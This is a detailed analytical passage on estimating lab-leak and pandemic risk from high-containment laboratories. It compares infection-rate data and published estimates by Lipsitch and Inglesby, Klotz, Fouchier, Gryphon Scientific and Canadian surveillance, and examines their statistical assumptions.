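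P(spread) is the chance that an infection goes unnoticed, or gets past attempts to contain it, and reaches other people. P(pandemic) is the chance that this spread becomes a pandemic. Most published estimates merge the two into one number. The chain is like an event tree with a single path, and it leaves out theft, leaks from the building and other escape routes. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The pandemic risk of an accidental lab leak of enhanced flu virus* (2020), the unnoticed infection of a worker is the only escape route with considerable data.

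### The American infection reports

Most estimates of the infection rate use the same American records. US laboratories that hold "select agents", pathogens and toxins the government lists as especially dangerous, must register with the government and report any theft, loss or release. Henkel, Miller and Weyant, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), summarised the reports for 2004 to 2010. According to Cossins's *Dude, Where's My SARS?*, they found 639 releases and 11 infected workers, ten with bacteria and one with a fungus. None of the 11 died or infected anyone else.

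The lack of onward spread is only weak evidence that future laboratory infections would not spread. Many of the infections in the select agent records are with bacteria such as *Brucella*, which people rarely pass to each other, so they are a poor guide to how an influenza virus would spread. Even for pathogens of the same kind, 11 infections without onward spread are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of spread as high as 24% per infection.

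Four of the 11 infections happened in laboratories at biosafety level 3. An average of 292 registered facilities operated over the seven years, so

4 / (292 × 7) = 4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. The numerator covers only level 3, but the denominator also includes facilities at levels 2 and 4, because the CDC did not publish separate totals. This makes the rate for level 3 too low. On the other hand, the 292 are registered "entities", such as a university or a company, and one entity may have several high-containment laboratories. This makes the rate per laboratory too high. If half of the entities worked at level 3 and each of those had three laboratories (both numbers are invented), the rate would be 0.13%. Chance adds further uncertainty. The 95% interval for four observed events is 1.09 to 10.24 expected events, as it was for four core melts, and this gives a range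 from 0.05% to 0.5% even if the denominator is right.

Some analysts describe the four infections as the infections at level 3, while others describe them as infections that nobody detected or reported before the worker went home. If the second description is right, all four were already escapes, and it would be a mistake to reduce the figure again for the chance that someone notices the infection.

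### Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate

The calculation became controversial because of experiments with H5N1, an avian influenza virus that does not spread easily between people but has killed about 60% of those known to have been infected. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and some coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

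*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause and included an illustrative calculation of the risk. The next table lists the inputs to that calculation.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | at least 0.2% | Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, from the CDC reports |
| Infections per full-time worker-year (alternative) | about 1% | Three infections in 634,500 hours of level 3 work, 1982 to 2003, at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) |
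| Chance that an infection leads to global spread | 5% to 60% | Simple epidemic models; one detailed simulation gave 10% to 20% |
| Share of the world's population infected | 24% to 38% | Past influenza pandemics |
| World population | 7 billion | |
| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% | A greatly weakened strain; known human cases of H5N1 |

Multiplying the first and third inputs gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year of causing a pandemic. The published death toll for such a pandemic is 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure appears to be a slip. The inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion, and Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* reports the range as 20 million to 1.6 billion. The slip hardly affects the final result of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, since 2,000 is 0.01% of 20 million.

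The highest expected death toll is about 700 times the lowest. The share of infected people who die accounts for a factor of 60, and the chance of global spread accounts for a factor of 12. The infection rate adds nothing to the range because Lipsitch and Inglesby entered it as a single number. The highest estimate assumes the worst value for every input at once, including a virus that spreads like pandemic influenza and is as deadly as H5N1.

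The alternative rate gives 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. Comparing this range with the per-laboratory figures requires an assumption about how many full-time workers a laboratory has. At the NIAID rate, a laboratory with ten would have an infection about every ten years, fifty times as often as the CDC reports suggest.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their figures could be too high, because many laboratories doing this work have stronger protection than level 3 requires, vaccines and antiviral drugs may stop an infection, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. The figures could also be too low, because the denominator overstates the number of level 3 laboratory-years and other countries may have weaker standards than the United States. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted impartial assessors to replace their example with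 a fuller analysis.

### Klotz and Sylvester's estimates

Lynn Klotz, a physical biochemist at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, had been making similar calculations since 2012 with the science journalist Edward Sylvester. Some of their results are chances of an escape and others are chances of a pandemic, and they cover different numbers of laboratories and years, so they are easy to misquote. In HuffPost's *Managing Risks That Endanger Health*, they put the chance of at least one escape from 42 laboratories at 80% over 12.8 years. Undark reports another version of the 2012 result, a 50% chance in five and a half years. Both figures imply an escape rate of about 0.3% per laboratory-year. Klotz later told Undark that the 2012 results were out of date.

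Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, used the CDC reports instead, which gave them 0.2% per laboratory-year. They assumed that ten laboratories would do this kind of influenza research for ten years and calculated

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or an 18% chance of at least one escape. They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1% to 30%, depending on how contagious the virus is, how the worker commutes and whether the worker's contacts go into quarantine. Together these imply a chance of a pandemic between about 0.2% and 5% over the ten years.

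Their article's headline figure of 27% comes from a worst case that replaces the CDC rate of 0.2% per year with 2.4%. The higher rate is based on a federal assessment of a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas, which estimated a 70% chance of a release causing infection during the laboratory's 50-year life. At that rate, the chance of an escape from ten laboratories in ten years rises to 91%, and 30% of 91% is 27%. The Kansas figure is a poor substitute for the CDC rate because it concerned foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads among livestock, and included escapes by routes other than infected workers.

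*The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* (Klotz, 2019) recalculated the rate from longer records. It counts ten undetected or unreported infections, and four more that might qualify, in the select agent reports for 2003 to 2017. Those reports cover 4,067 entity-years, so the rate is 0.25% to 0.34% per entity-year. The ten infections came from seven incidents, one of which infected three people. An analyst estimating the chance of at least one escape should count incidents, just as a test that assumes independent accidents counts Fukushima once. Counting the seven incidents gives 0.17% per entity-year.

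Klotz also obtained 187 incident reports that laboratories had sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). These contained 13 undetected or unreported infections, four of them latent tuberculosis, which is not contagious. He calculated the infection rate in two ways. Counting each institution from the year of its first report gave 458 entity-years and a rate of 2.8% per entity-year. Counting all 58 institutions from 2004 gave 812 entity-years and a rate of 1.6%.

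Klotz called 1.6% the most conservative figure from the NIH reports, but both denominators include only institutions that reported at least one incident. An institution with no incidents adds nothing to either denominator, so the method would overestimate the rate even if every laboratory reported every incident. Klotz could not explain why the NIH reports gave a rate about five to ten times higher than the select agent reports, but leaving out these institutions is probably part of the reason.

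He identified at least 14 institutions that had published the kind of influenza research he was concerned about. At the lower select agent rate, the chance of an escape from at least one of them is 3.4% in one year and 16% in five. He assumed a 15% chance that an escape starts a pandemic, so the five-year chance of a pandemic is 2.4% (the manuscript prints 2.5%). A pandemic that infected 15% of the world and killed 2% of those infected would cause about 23 million deaths, so each institution would cause an average of 8,700 deaths per year of research. If the virus were no deadlier than seasonal influenza, the average would be 109.

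### Fouchier's estimate of one in a million

In January 2015, Fouchier answered Lipsitch and Inglesby in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, arguing that historical averages ignored both the type of pathogen and the safeguards in his own facility. He started from four infections in about 70,000 person-years of approved access to select agents and adjusted that rate step by step to less than one infection per ten million person-years. For a facility that ten people may enter, that is less than one infection per million years.

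The next table converts his steps into infections per million laboratory-years, which shows where the gap of about 2,000 comes from.

| Step | Divides the rate by | Infections per million laboratory-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | – | 1,957 |
| Count only viruses, and replace zero infections with one as an upper limit | 4 | 489 |
| Ten people with access instead of an average of 34 | 3.4 | 143 |
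| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs | 10 | 14 |
| Vaccination, assumed 65% effective | 2.9 | 5 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure, assumed 80% effective | 5 | 1 |

Fouchier did not present the number of workers as a safeguard, but it affects his calculation when he switches from laboratories to people. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because fewer workers should mean fewer infections. However, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that people with approved access differ greatly in how much time they spend in the laboratory. They preferred NIAID's rate, which is based on hours actually worked. That rate is about 170 times higher than four infections in 70,000 person-years. Differences in working hours alone could hardly explain that gap, so per-worker rates are even less settled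 than per-laboratory rates.

### Virus work and the zero in the numerator

None of the 11 infections in the CDC reports involved a virus, and Fouchier concluded that virus work has a rate below one in 2,044 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby found two errors in this inference. First, he removed the bacterial infections from the numerator but left the bacterial laboratories in the denominator, so the result could not serve as an upper limit for virus work. Second, he divided one by the exposure, but when the count is zero, as for reactors without accidents, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the exposure.

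Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, that limit would be 0.15%, close to the rate Fouchier was trying to reduce. Suppose instead that a quarter of them did (an invented share). A true rate of 0.2% would then predict one virus infection in seven years, with a 36% chance of none. The absence of virus infections is therefore weak evidence that virus work is safer. Lipsitch and Inglesby added that workers had caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and that they knew of no evidence that bacteriology laboratories have more accidents.

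Fouchier also pointed to a decade of influenza transmission studies without a recorded infection. He later said that just over a handful of laboratories had done such work with avian viruses. If the infection rate were 0.2% per laboratory-year, six laboratories would have an 89% chance of going ten years without an infection, so this record cannot be used to distinguish between his estimate and his critics'.

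### Credit for the safeguards

Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured how much the facility's equipment and training reduce infections, and assumed "at least a factor of 10". Lipsitch and Inglesby called this number arbitrary but agreed that assessors should give some credit for the extra protection. Klotz made the same tenfold allowance in one of his calculations, so this assumption explains little of his disagreement with Fouchier.

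Reducing the 0.2% rate to account for vaccination and drugs counts those measures twice, because the rate comes from laboratories that already vaccinated workers against many of the pathogens they handled and treated them promptly after suspected exposures. A vaccine that matches the original strain also may not work against an altered one, and some of the experiments used subtypes that had no licensed vaccine.

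Safeguards can also fail together. In 2014 the CDC disclosed three incidents, involving anthrax, Ebola virus and a sample contaminated with H5N1, in which staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they believed it was harmless. Once a sample has left the building, the lab's sealed cabinets and trained, vaccinated workers can't protect the people who open it. Fouchier replied that none of these incidents had infected anyone, which is a fair reason to leave them out of the infection count. But they still show how a single mistake can bypass several of the safeguards in his calculation. Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, records the critics' broader view that such errors show a general failure of the procedures Fouchier's estimate depends on.

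Fouchier reduced the chance of onward spread even more. He started from the same 5% to 60% as his critics and divided it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus. He divided it by another 100 because quarantine would leave an infected worker with one contact or none instead of about 100, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. Together, these divisions lower the chance 20,000-fold, to between 2.5 and 30 in a million. Combined with the infection rate, this gives less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years for the whole facility.

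Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and drugs would reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, based on clinical studies. They also noted that drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Dividing by five for the drugs that prevent infection and by 100 for quarantine gives a combined reduction of 500. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed (an invented number), the remaining risk is

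0.1 + 0.9 / 500 ≈ 0.10

so the two measures together reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they work after a known exposure. Missed exposures act as a common-cause failure, as a shared fuel tank does for diesel generators.

Simulations suggest that missed exposures are a serious concern. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) simulated an escape in a population like that of the Netherlands and found a 5% to 15% chance that nobody would detect it. Klotz later cited this range as the chance of a pandemic, which is a different quantity. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) simulated one worker infected with a virus like the original COVID-19 strain. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak of at least 50 people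 within 100 days was 42%. Weekly testing and isolation lowered it to between 20% and 30%, and five good tests a week lowered it to 12%.

That virus is not influenza, and the simulated workers had no known exposure that would have sent them into quarantine immediately. But the results still cast doubt on the claim that quarantine reduces risk a hundredfold on average across all infections, because infections that nobody expected are the most likely to spread.

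Fouchier's claim that ferret-adapted viruses would spread poorly in people undermined one justification for the experiments, that they would help researchers recognise natural viruses that might cause a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that if adaptation to ferrets often weakens a virus in humans, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for prediction. In their example, only one in four ferret-adapted viruses is dangerous to people. The risk then falls by three quarters, which is far less than the total reduction Fouchier proposed. Three of every four warnings based on the experiments would also be false.

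### The second exchange

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the risk for all laboratories together rather than for one, assuming 30 laboratories working for ten years. The chance of at least one infection reaching the community was 45% with an escape rate of 2 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, 5.8% with 2 in 10,000 (his guess for a very careful laboratory) and 0.03% with Fouchier's 1 in a million.

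Klotz argued that even the last figure was too high. If an escaped infection had a 10% chance of starting a pandemic and the pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll across the 30 laboratories would be 4,200 deaths over ten years, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with 14 potential deaths a year. But Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate and not his estimate of onward spread. If the chance of spread is 1 in 100,000 instead of 10%, the expected toll across all 30 laboratories is less than one death over the ten years.

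Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*, complained that Klotz had replaced his estimate of onward spread without giving a reason. He said that only a few laboratories did such work, all with rigorous safety practices, and that 140 million deaths was inconsistent with past influenza pandemics. He conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points: the factor of ten for his facility was an assumption that needed more analysis, vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses, and biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

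In a statement to the US government's biosecurity advisers, included in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015*, Klotz said the biggest problem with the reply was that Fouchier had never addressed the calculation of potential deaths. Fouchier had in fact disputed most of the calculation's inputs, but he had not offered his own estimate of deaths. Neither man had measured how often infections in these laboratories spread.

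Fouchier's January letter had also argued that a natural pandemic was orders of magnitude more likely than one from a laboratory, because natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, or about 3% per year. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten laboratories would add 0.1% to 1% per year, which is smaller but not always negligible. Fouchier's argument therefore depends on the same disputed estimate and doesn't independently support it.

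### Forty-two laboratories over ten years

The 42 laboratories in Klotz and Sylvester's 2012 estimate are a useful example for comparing the rates. Over ten years they accumulate 420 laboratory-years, and the chance of at least one escape is

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁴²⁰

where p is the chance of an escape in one laboratory-year. The next table treats every infection as an escape, as Klotz does. The third row starts from four infections in 70,000 person-years and accepts Fouchier's ten workers and his factor of ten for the facility, but leaves out his adjustments for viruses, vaccines and drugs.

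| Basis of the rate | Escapes per laboratory-year | At least one escape from 42 laboratories in ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years | 2 in 1,000 | 57% |
| Klotz's guess for a very careful laboratory | 2 in 10,000 | 8% |
| Fouchier's adjustments for workers and facility only | 5.7 in 100,000 | 2.4% |
| All of Fouchier's adjustments | 1 in a million | 0.04% |

If the first rate is right, we should expect an escape within a decade or so, but the last rate is low enough to practically ignore. For laboratories with strong protection, the two middle rates are as defensible as either extreme. Both depend on a guess about how much that protection helps, and the third rate also depends on the doubtful count of person-years.

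Fouchier described his result as less than one infection every million years. Klotz objected that this left unclear how likely an infection was within that time. At a rate of one in a million per year, the chance of at least one infection in a million years is 63%, as it is for any exposure with one expected event. Klotz's calculation was correct, and although Fouchier joked in response that he hoped to finish his research sooner, Klotz was only asking what the phrase meant.

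The wording also makes the rate for one small laboratory sound like the rate for the whole field. At the same rate, 42 laboratories would average one infection every 24,000 years, and a larger or less careful group would have them more often. The phrase also doesn't account for a possible error in the calculation. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument to Fouchier's estimate. If there is a 1% chance that his adjustments are wrong and the real rate is 2 in 1,000, the expected rate is about 21 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

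Confirming Fouchier's rate from experience would take about three million laboratory-years without an infection, or more than 70,000 years for 42 laboratories.

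## Modelling laboratory accidents when the records are incomplete

Since infections are too rare to confirm a very low rate, some analysts build the rate from parts, as reactor engineers do. They list the kinds of accident that could infect a worker and follow each one through the laboratory's safeguards. For one kind of accident,

infections per laboratory-year = tasks per year × P(mistake) × P(safeguards fail) × P(infection)

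Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory performs a task 500 times a year and that workers make a dangerous mistake one time in 100. The safeguards fail to prevent exposure after one mistake in 1,000, and one exposure in ten causes an infection. The rate is 500 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0005 infections a year, or one in 2,000 laboratory-years. The analyst adds up the rates for all kinds of accident to get the laboratory's total, then multiplies it by the chance that an infection spreads.

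### Gryphon Scientific's accident model

During the funding pause that began in 2014, the US government commissioned a model of this kind to assess gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. The NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific under a $1.1 million contract, according to *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. Gryphon finished the assessment, which is more than 1,000 pages long, in April 2016.

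Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarised the design of Gryphon's analysis for the government's biosecurity advisers. Gryphon multiplied the probability of an infection outside containment by the probability that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and by the harm a global outbreak would do. It estimated the first with fault trees, the second by simulating chains of infection in which each patient infects a random number of others, and the third with a larger epidemic model.

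Gryphon Scientific's *Supplemental Information—Detailed Descriptions of the Fault Tree Analyses* explains the first step. (It belongs to the 2016 assessment but can appear with a later date because Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) reposted the material.) In Gryphon's trees, most safeguards let some fraction of the material through, and the model multiplies these fractions along each path to calculate how much reaches the worker. As in reactor assessments, the model repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from each input's range.

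The way values are spread within those ranges strongly affects the result. Gryphon put the chance that a worker breaks a standard rule between 0.05% and 5%. If every value in that range were equally likely, the middle value would be about 2.5%. Gryphon instead spread the values evenly on a logarithmic scale, as it did for any range wider than a factor of ten, which gives a middle value of 0.5%. For an accident that needs three broken rules, multiplying three such middle values turns this fivefold difference into one of more than a hundredfold. A logarithmic scale is sensible when nobody knows even the order of magnitude, but it gives more weight to low values.

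Gryphon also had to decide whether safeguards fail independently. Workers in these laboratories usually wear two pairs of gloves, and studies put the overall failure rate of a single pair at about 7.7%. Squaring this gives 0.6% for both pairs, which Gryphon used as the most likely value. The top of its range, 32%, is the highest failure rate found for one pair, used in case whatever defeats one pair defeats both. This is the same common-cause problem as with the diesel generators, and Gryphon addressed it openly for gloves but was less careful with human error. Its tree for one routine accident gives almost every rule the same 0.05% to 5% chance of being broken, even when the worker has just broken another. A tired or badly trained worker will probably break several, so the model is likely to underestimate accidents that need more than one lapse.

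### Human error and borrowed failure rates

Gryphon found that human error contributed most to the risk of an accident. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) gives three reasons. Most routes to an infection begin with a human mistake, people fail more often than equipment does, and a worker who hides or mishandles an exposure can make its consequences much worse.

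The numbers behind this finding mostly came from outside biology. Ritterson and Casagrande could find only one source with measurements of human error in biological laboratories, and it concerned animal bites among veterinary technicians. Earlier risk assessments had either left human error out or used one rate for every kind of mistake. Gryphon therefore borrowed rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. A nuclear control room has detailed written procedures and a crew who check each other, so its error rates may be too low for a researcher working alone. They could also be too high for a simple task that the researcher has done many times.

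The comparison between human error and equipment failure is also uncertain. Ritterson and Casagrande report that an exhaust fan is about 30 times less likely to fail than a worker is to respond wrongly to the alarm. The supplement's text gives a yearly chance of fan failure between 0.015% and 23%, from two sources on nuclear and fusion plants. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 0.6%, about the same as the middle value for ignoring an alarm. The supplement's table has a much lower minimum, which lowers the middle value to 0.007%. The fan is much more reliable than the worker only if the table's range is used. Accident reports are better evidence that human error is important. Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69% of the infections in their review to procedural errors, a category broad enough to include poor training.

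Once somebody is infected, the properties of the virus matter more than those of the laboratory. Casagrande concluded that a modified influenza virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected. One deliberate, secret infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years would match the total risk from accidents, because nobody would be monitoring or isolating the victim. An estimate based on accidents alone leaves out the risk from such acts.

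### Relative and absolute risk

The NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Ritterson and Casagrande write that Gryphon had to give relative risks instead because data were missing. The next table shows Casagrande's figures for the chance of a laboratory-acquired infection, with seasonal influenza set at 1. MERS is a severe respiratory disease caused by a relative of the SARS virus.

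| Virus | Biosafety level | Chance of infection relative to seasonal influenza | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seasonal influenza | 2 | 1 | – |
| Avian influenza (including infections of wild birds) | 3 | 0.43 | 0.21 to 0.90 |
| Pandemic influenza | 3 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| SARS | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| MERS | 3 | 0.01 | 0.006 to 0.02 |

These ranges are narrow for a model whose inputs span factors of 100 or more, but a ratio can be more precise than the two rates it compares. If workers at both levels spill material ten times as often as Gryphon assumed, both infection rates rise tenfold and the ratio stays the same. Errors don't always cancel, though, because level 3 adds safeguards, such as respirators, that also depend on people following rules. If an infection takes one broken rule at level 2 and two at level 3, with the same chance *e* of breaking each, the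 level 3 rate divided by the level 2 rate is e²/e, or *e*. A tenfold increase in the error rate would then raise the ratio tenfold too. Laboratories with careless staff would get much less benefit from level 3 than the table suggests.

A relative risk is enough for choosing between two ways of doing the same research. It is no help in deciding whether to do the research at all, because a tenth of an unknown risk is still unknown. Gryphon's draft did include a short section on absolute risk, which Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, quotes at length. Gryphon knew of no infections in about 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza, over 20 years. It supposed that three had happened without anyone reporting them, which gives

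3 / (100 × 20) = 0.0015

or 0.15% per laboratory-year. Three also happens to be the 95% upper limit on the expected number when the observed number is zero. So the guess is as high as a complete record would allow, but nobody thinks the record is complete. Klotz found it hard to believe that no one had been infected in 20 years. A worker who catches seasonal influenza in the laboratory may have no symptoms, or may assume that the infection came from a family member.

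For seasonal influenza, the draft estimated about a 2% chance that an infection causes a local outbreak and about a 20% chance that a local outbreak becomes a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a 0.4% chance, or 1 in 250, that an infection leads to a pandemic, which is 12 to 150 times lower than the probabilities Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The draft concluded that the 100 laboratories might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. According to Undark, the final report estimated one infection every 3 to 8.5 years in American influenza and coronavirus laboratories, with the same 1 in 250 chance of a pandemic.

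Klotz objected that a single infected worker can start a pandemic directly, so the 2% chance of a local outbreak was an unnecessary step and the true chance of a pandemic could be 50 times higher. The step is valid, since every pandemic begins with a local outbreak, but the 2% is doubtful. According to Casagrande's own slides, most influenza patients in the community infect at least one other person. A 2% chance of an outbreak therefore seems to require laboratories to notice and isolate nearly all their infected workers. The missed exposures that undermined Fouchier's estimate would undermine this one as well.

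Klotz then used Gryphon's numbers to estimate deaths from research on avian influenza adapted to spread between mammals. He assumed the precautions of a SARS laboratory, so he multiplied 0.15% by 0.03 to get the infection rate, and then by 0.4% for the chance of a pandemic. This gives about 1.8 pandemics per 10 million laboratory-years. At 90 million deaths per pandemic, that averages 16 deaths per laboratory-year. The 0.03 fits influenza poorly because it depends on the SARS virus as well as on the precautions. Gryphon's ratio for pandemic influenza, 0.10, would raise the average to about 55. Both averages support Klotz's point that a return period of thousands of years can seem safe even when the expected number of deaths is high.

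### Published cases without a denominator

The 309 infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review of 2000 to 2021 came from 94 reports and involved 51 pathogens, and eight people died. It is tempting to divide 309 by 22 years and call the result a rate, but a count of published cases is a product of three unknown quantities:

published cases = infections per laboratory-year × laboratory-years × P(publication)

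The review supplies only the left-hand side, the number of recorded infections. It lists 238 infections in the United States and 11 in China, but this does not mean that American laboratories are 22 times as dangerous as Chinese ones. The search covered English, Chinese and German, and most of the cases came from a few large reports. Nine online articles account for 166 of the 309 infections. One *Salmonella* outbreak in American teaching and clinical laboratories accounts for 109, including some children who lived with a student or employee.

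Published cases can still count against a very low rate, because the true number of infections is at least as high as the published number. Gryphon's draft figures imply 0.15% × 0.03, or 4.5 infections per 100,000 laboratory-years, for SARS. If 200 laboratories had worked on SARS for 20 years (invented numbers), we would expect 0.18 infections at that rate, and the chance of three or more would be below 0.1%. Blacksell and colleagues count three escapes of the SARS virus. At least three of the four infected workers were in China or Taiwan, so American laboratories may be safer, but in that case Gryphon's figure should not be applied to the whole world.

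CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* describes a 2026 study of 1,126 incidents between 1900 and 2025, including 148 outbreaks and 81 deaths. Among the recorded incidents, the cause was the strongest predictor of an outbreak. Outbreaks make up 13% of these records, but the chance that an incident becomes an outbreak could be much lower, because smaller incidents may be less likely to be published. For example, if half of all outbreaks but only 1% of smaller incidents reached the literature, there would have been about 300 outbreaks and 98,000 smaller incidents, and the chance would be 0.3%.

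### Canada's mandatory reports

Canada has one of the few reporting systems with a known denominator, because every facility that works with pathogens above the lowest of four risk groups needs a licence and must report exposures to the Public Health Agency. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposure incidents in 2024, affecting 132 people. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences. One incident was a confirmed infection with the common bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and two were suspected infections. The next table groups the agency's annual figures.

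| Period | Licence-years | Exposure incidents | Suspected infections | Confirmed infections | Confirmed infections per 1,000 licence-years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 to 2019 | 3,721 | 246 | 13 | 7 | 1.9 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 3,074 | 125 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 1,057 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 1,052 | 71 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| All years | 8,904 | 507 | 19 | 14 | 1.6 |

Fourteen confirmed infections in 8,904 licence-years is a rate of about 0.16% per licence-year, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.26%. Including the suspected infections raises the rate to 0.37%. About one in 36 reported exposures led to a confirmed infection.

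The Canadian rate of 0.16% is close to both Gryphon's guess of 0.15% and the 0.2% from the American select agent reports, but this is probably a coincidence. A Canadian licence is a different unit from a laboratory or an American registered entity, and in 2024 only 73 of the 1,052 licences were for the two highest risk groups. If that number was similar in every year, those licences add up to about 660 licence-years. Even if none of the 14 infections happened under them, the 95% upper limit on their infection rate would be about 0.46%, higher than any of the three figures. So even the best national system in this comparison cannot show whether high-containment laboratories are safer than ordinary ones.

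Licences also cover very different amounts of work. In 2024 public health laboratories reported 262 exposure incidents per 1,000 licences, and private companies reported 11.5. Public health laboratories may be more dangerous, employ more people under each licence or report more conscientiously, but the published totals don't show which of these explains the difference. The totals still support Gryphon's main finding, since the laboratories cited human factors, such as a slip or a shortcut, in 62% of the incidents.

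### How each gap changes the estimate

Recorded infection rates are too low because some workers never know they were infected and others don't report it. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* describes workplaces where staff fear reprisals, and Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions worry about looking unsafe if they report more than others do. If laboratories report one infection in five, the true rate is five times the recorded one.

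The same gap makes infections look more dangerous than they are, because mild ones are the easiest to miss. The 2.6% death rate in Blacksell and colleagues' review is therefore probably too high. In principle, undercounting infections and overestimating their danger could cancel out. If one outbreak came from 100 infections but an analyst finds only 10 of them, the infection rate is ten times too low and the chance of spread ten times too high, so their product is right. The influenza estimates take the chance of spread from epidemic models, so nothing offsets their underestimated infection rates.

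Nobody knows how many laboratories there are, or how many people work in them. Ritterson and Casagrande wrote in 2017 that the United States did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Dividing accidents by an undercount of laboratories makes the rate per laboratory too high, but multiplying that rate by the same undercount cancels the error in the estimated total. However, an analyst who takes a rate from a well-documented country and multiplies it by too few laboratories will underestimate the world's risk. Chatham House (2023) reports that the number of laboratories is growing, so this error grows every year that the analyst keeps using an old count.

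Pooling pathogens can make the estimate too high or too low. Half of the infections in Blacksell and colleagues' review involved one type of *Salmonella*, and only one infection involved influenza. Applying the overall rate to high-containment influenza work would overstate the risk if teaching laboratories are more careless, or understate it if influenza is easier to catch. Pooling countries is more likely to understate the risk in places with poorer reporting, because most of the records come from places with relatively good reporting, which may also have better safety.

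Rare outbreaks are the most serious problem in estimating deaths. Suppose that a certain kind of laboratory starts a pandemic once in 100,000 laboratory-years and that each pandemic kills ten million people. The true average is then 100 deaths per laboratory-year. A record of 10,000 laboratory-years has a 90% chance of containing no pandemic, which would give an estimate near zero. With one pandemic in the record, the estimate would be about 1,000. Estimates made this way will usually be far too low and occasionally far too high. The Lanzhou vaccine plant is a smaller example of how much one outbreak can change a total, since its cases outnumber all the infections in the review by 34 to one.

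### Whether to publish an absolute number

Casagrande told Undark that the report discussed absolute risk only because it had to, and explained there why estimating such risk was a bad idea. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst at Carnegie Mellon University who advised on the review, doubted that a formal analysis was possible without better numbers. He thought that Gryphon had been conscientious, but that the result looked authoritative yet was too long and complex for anyone to check. Casagrande partly agreed, and said people could find support in the report for whatever they already believed.

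Klotz thinks there is enough data for an estimate, and that even a low probability is too high when the possible toll is so large. There is also a more basic reply to the sceptics, which is that a decision implies a number whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose an agency believes that a project will save 100 lives a year, and that a pandemic from the laboratory would kill 20 million people. If it weighs only expected deaths and approves the project, it is acting as though the chance of a pandemic is below

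100 / 20,000,000 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million per laboratory-year. The figures in Gryphon's draft give about 0.6 in a million for pandemic influenza at level 3, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's give 100 to 1,000. The agency could approve the project on the first estimate and would have to refuse it on the second. Declining to publish a number would only hide which estimate it had accepted.

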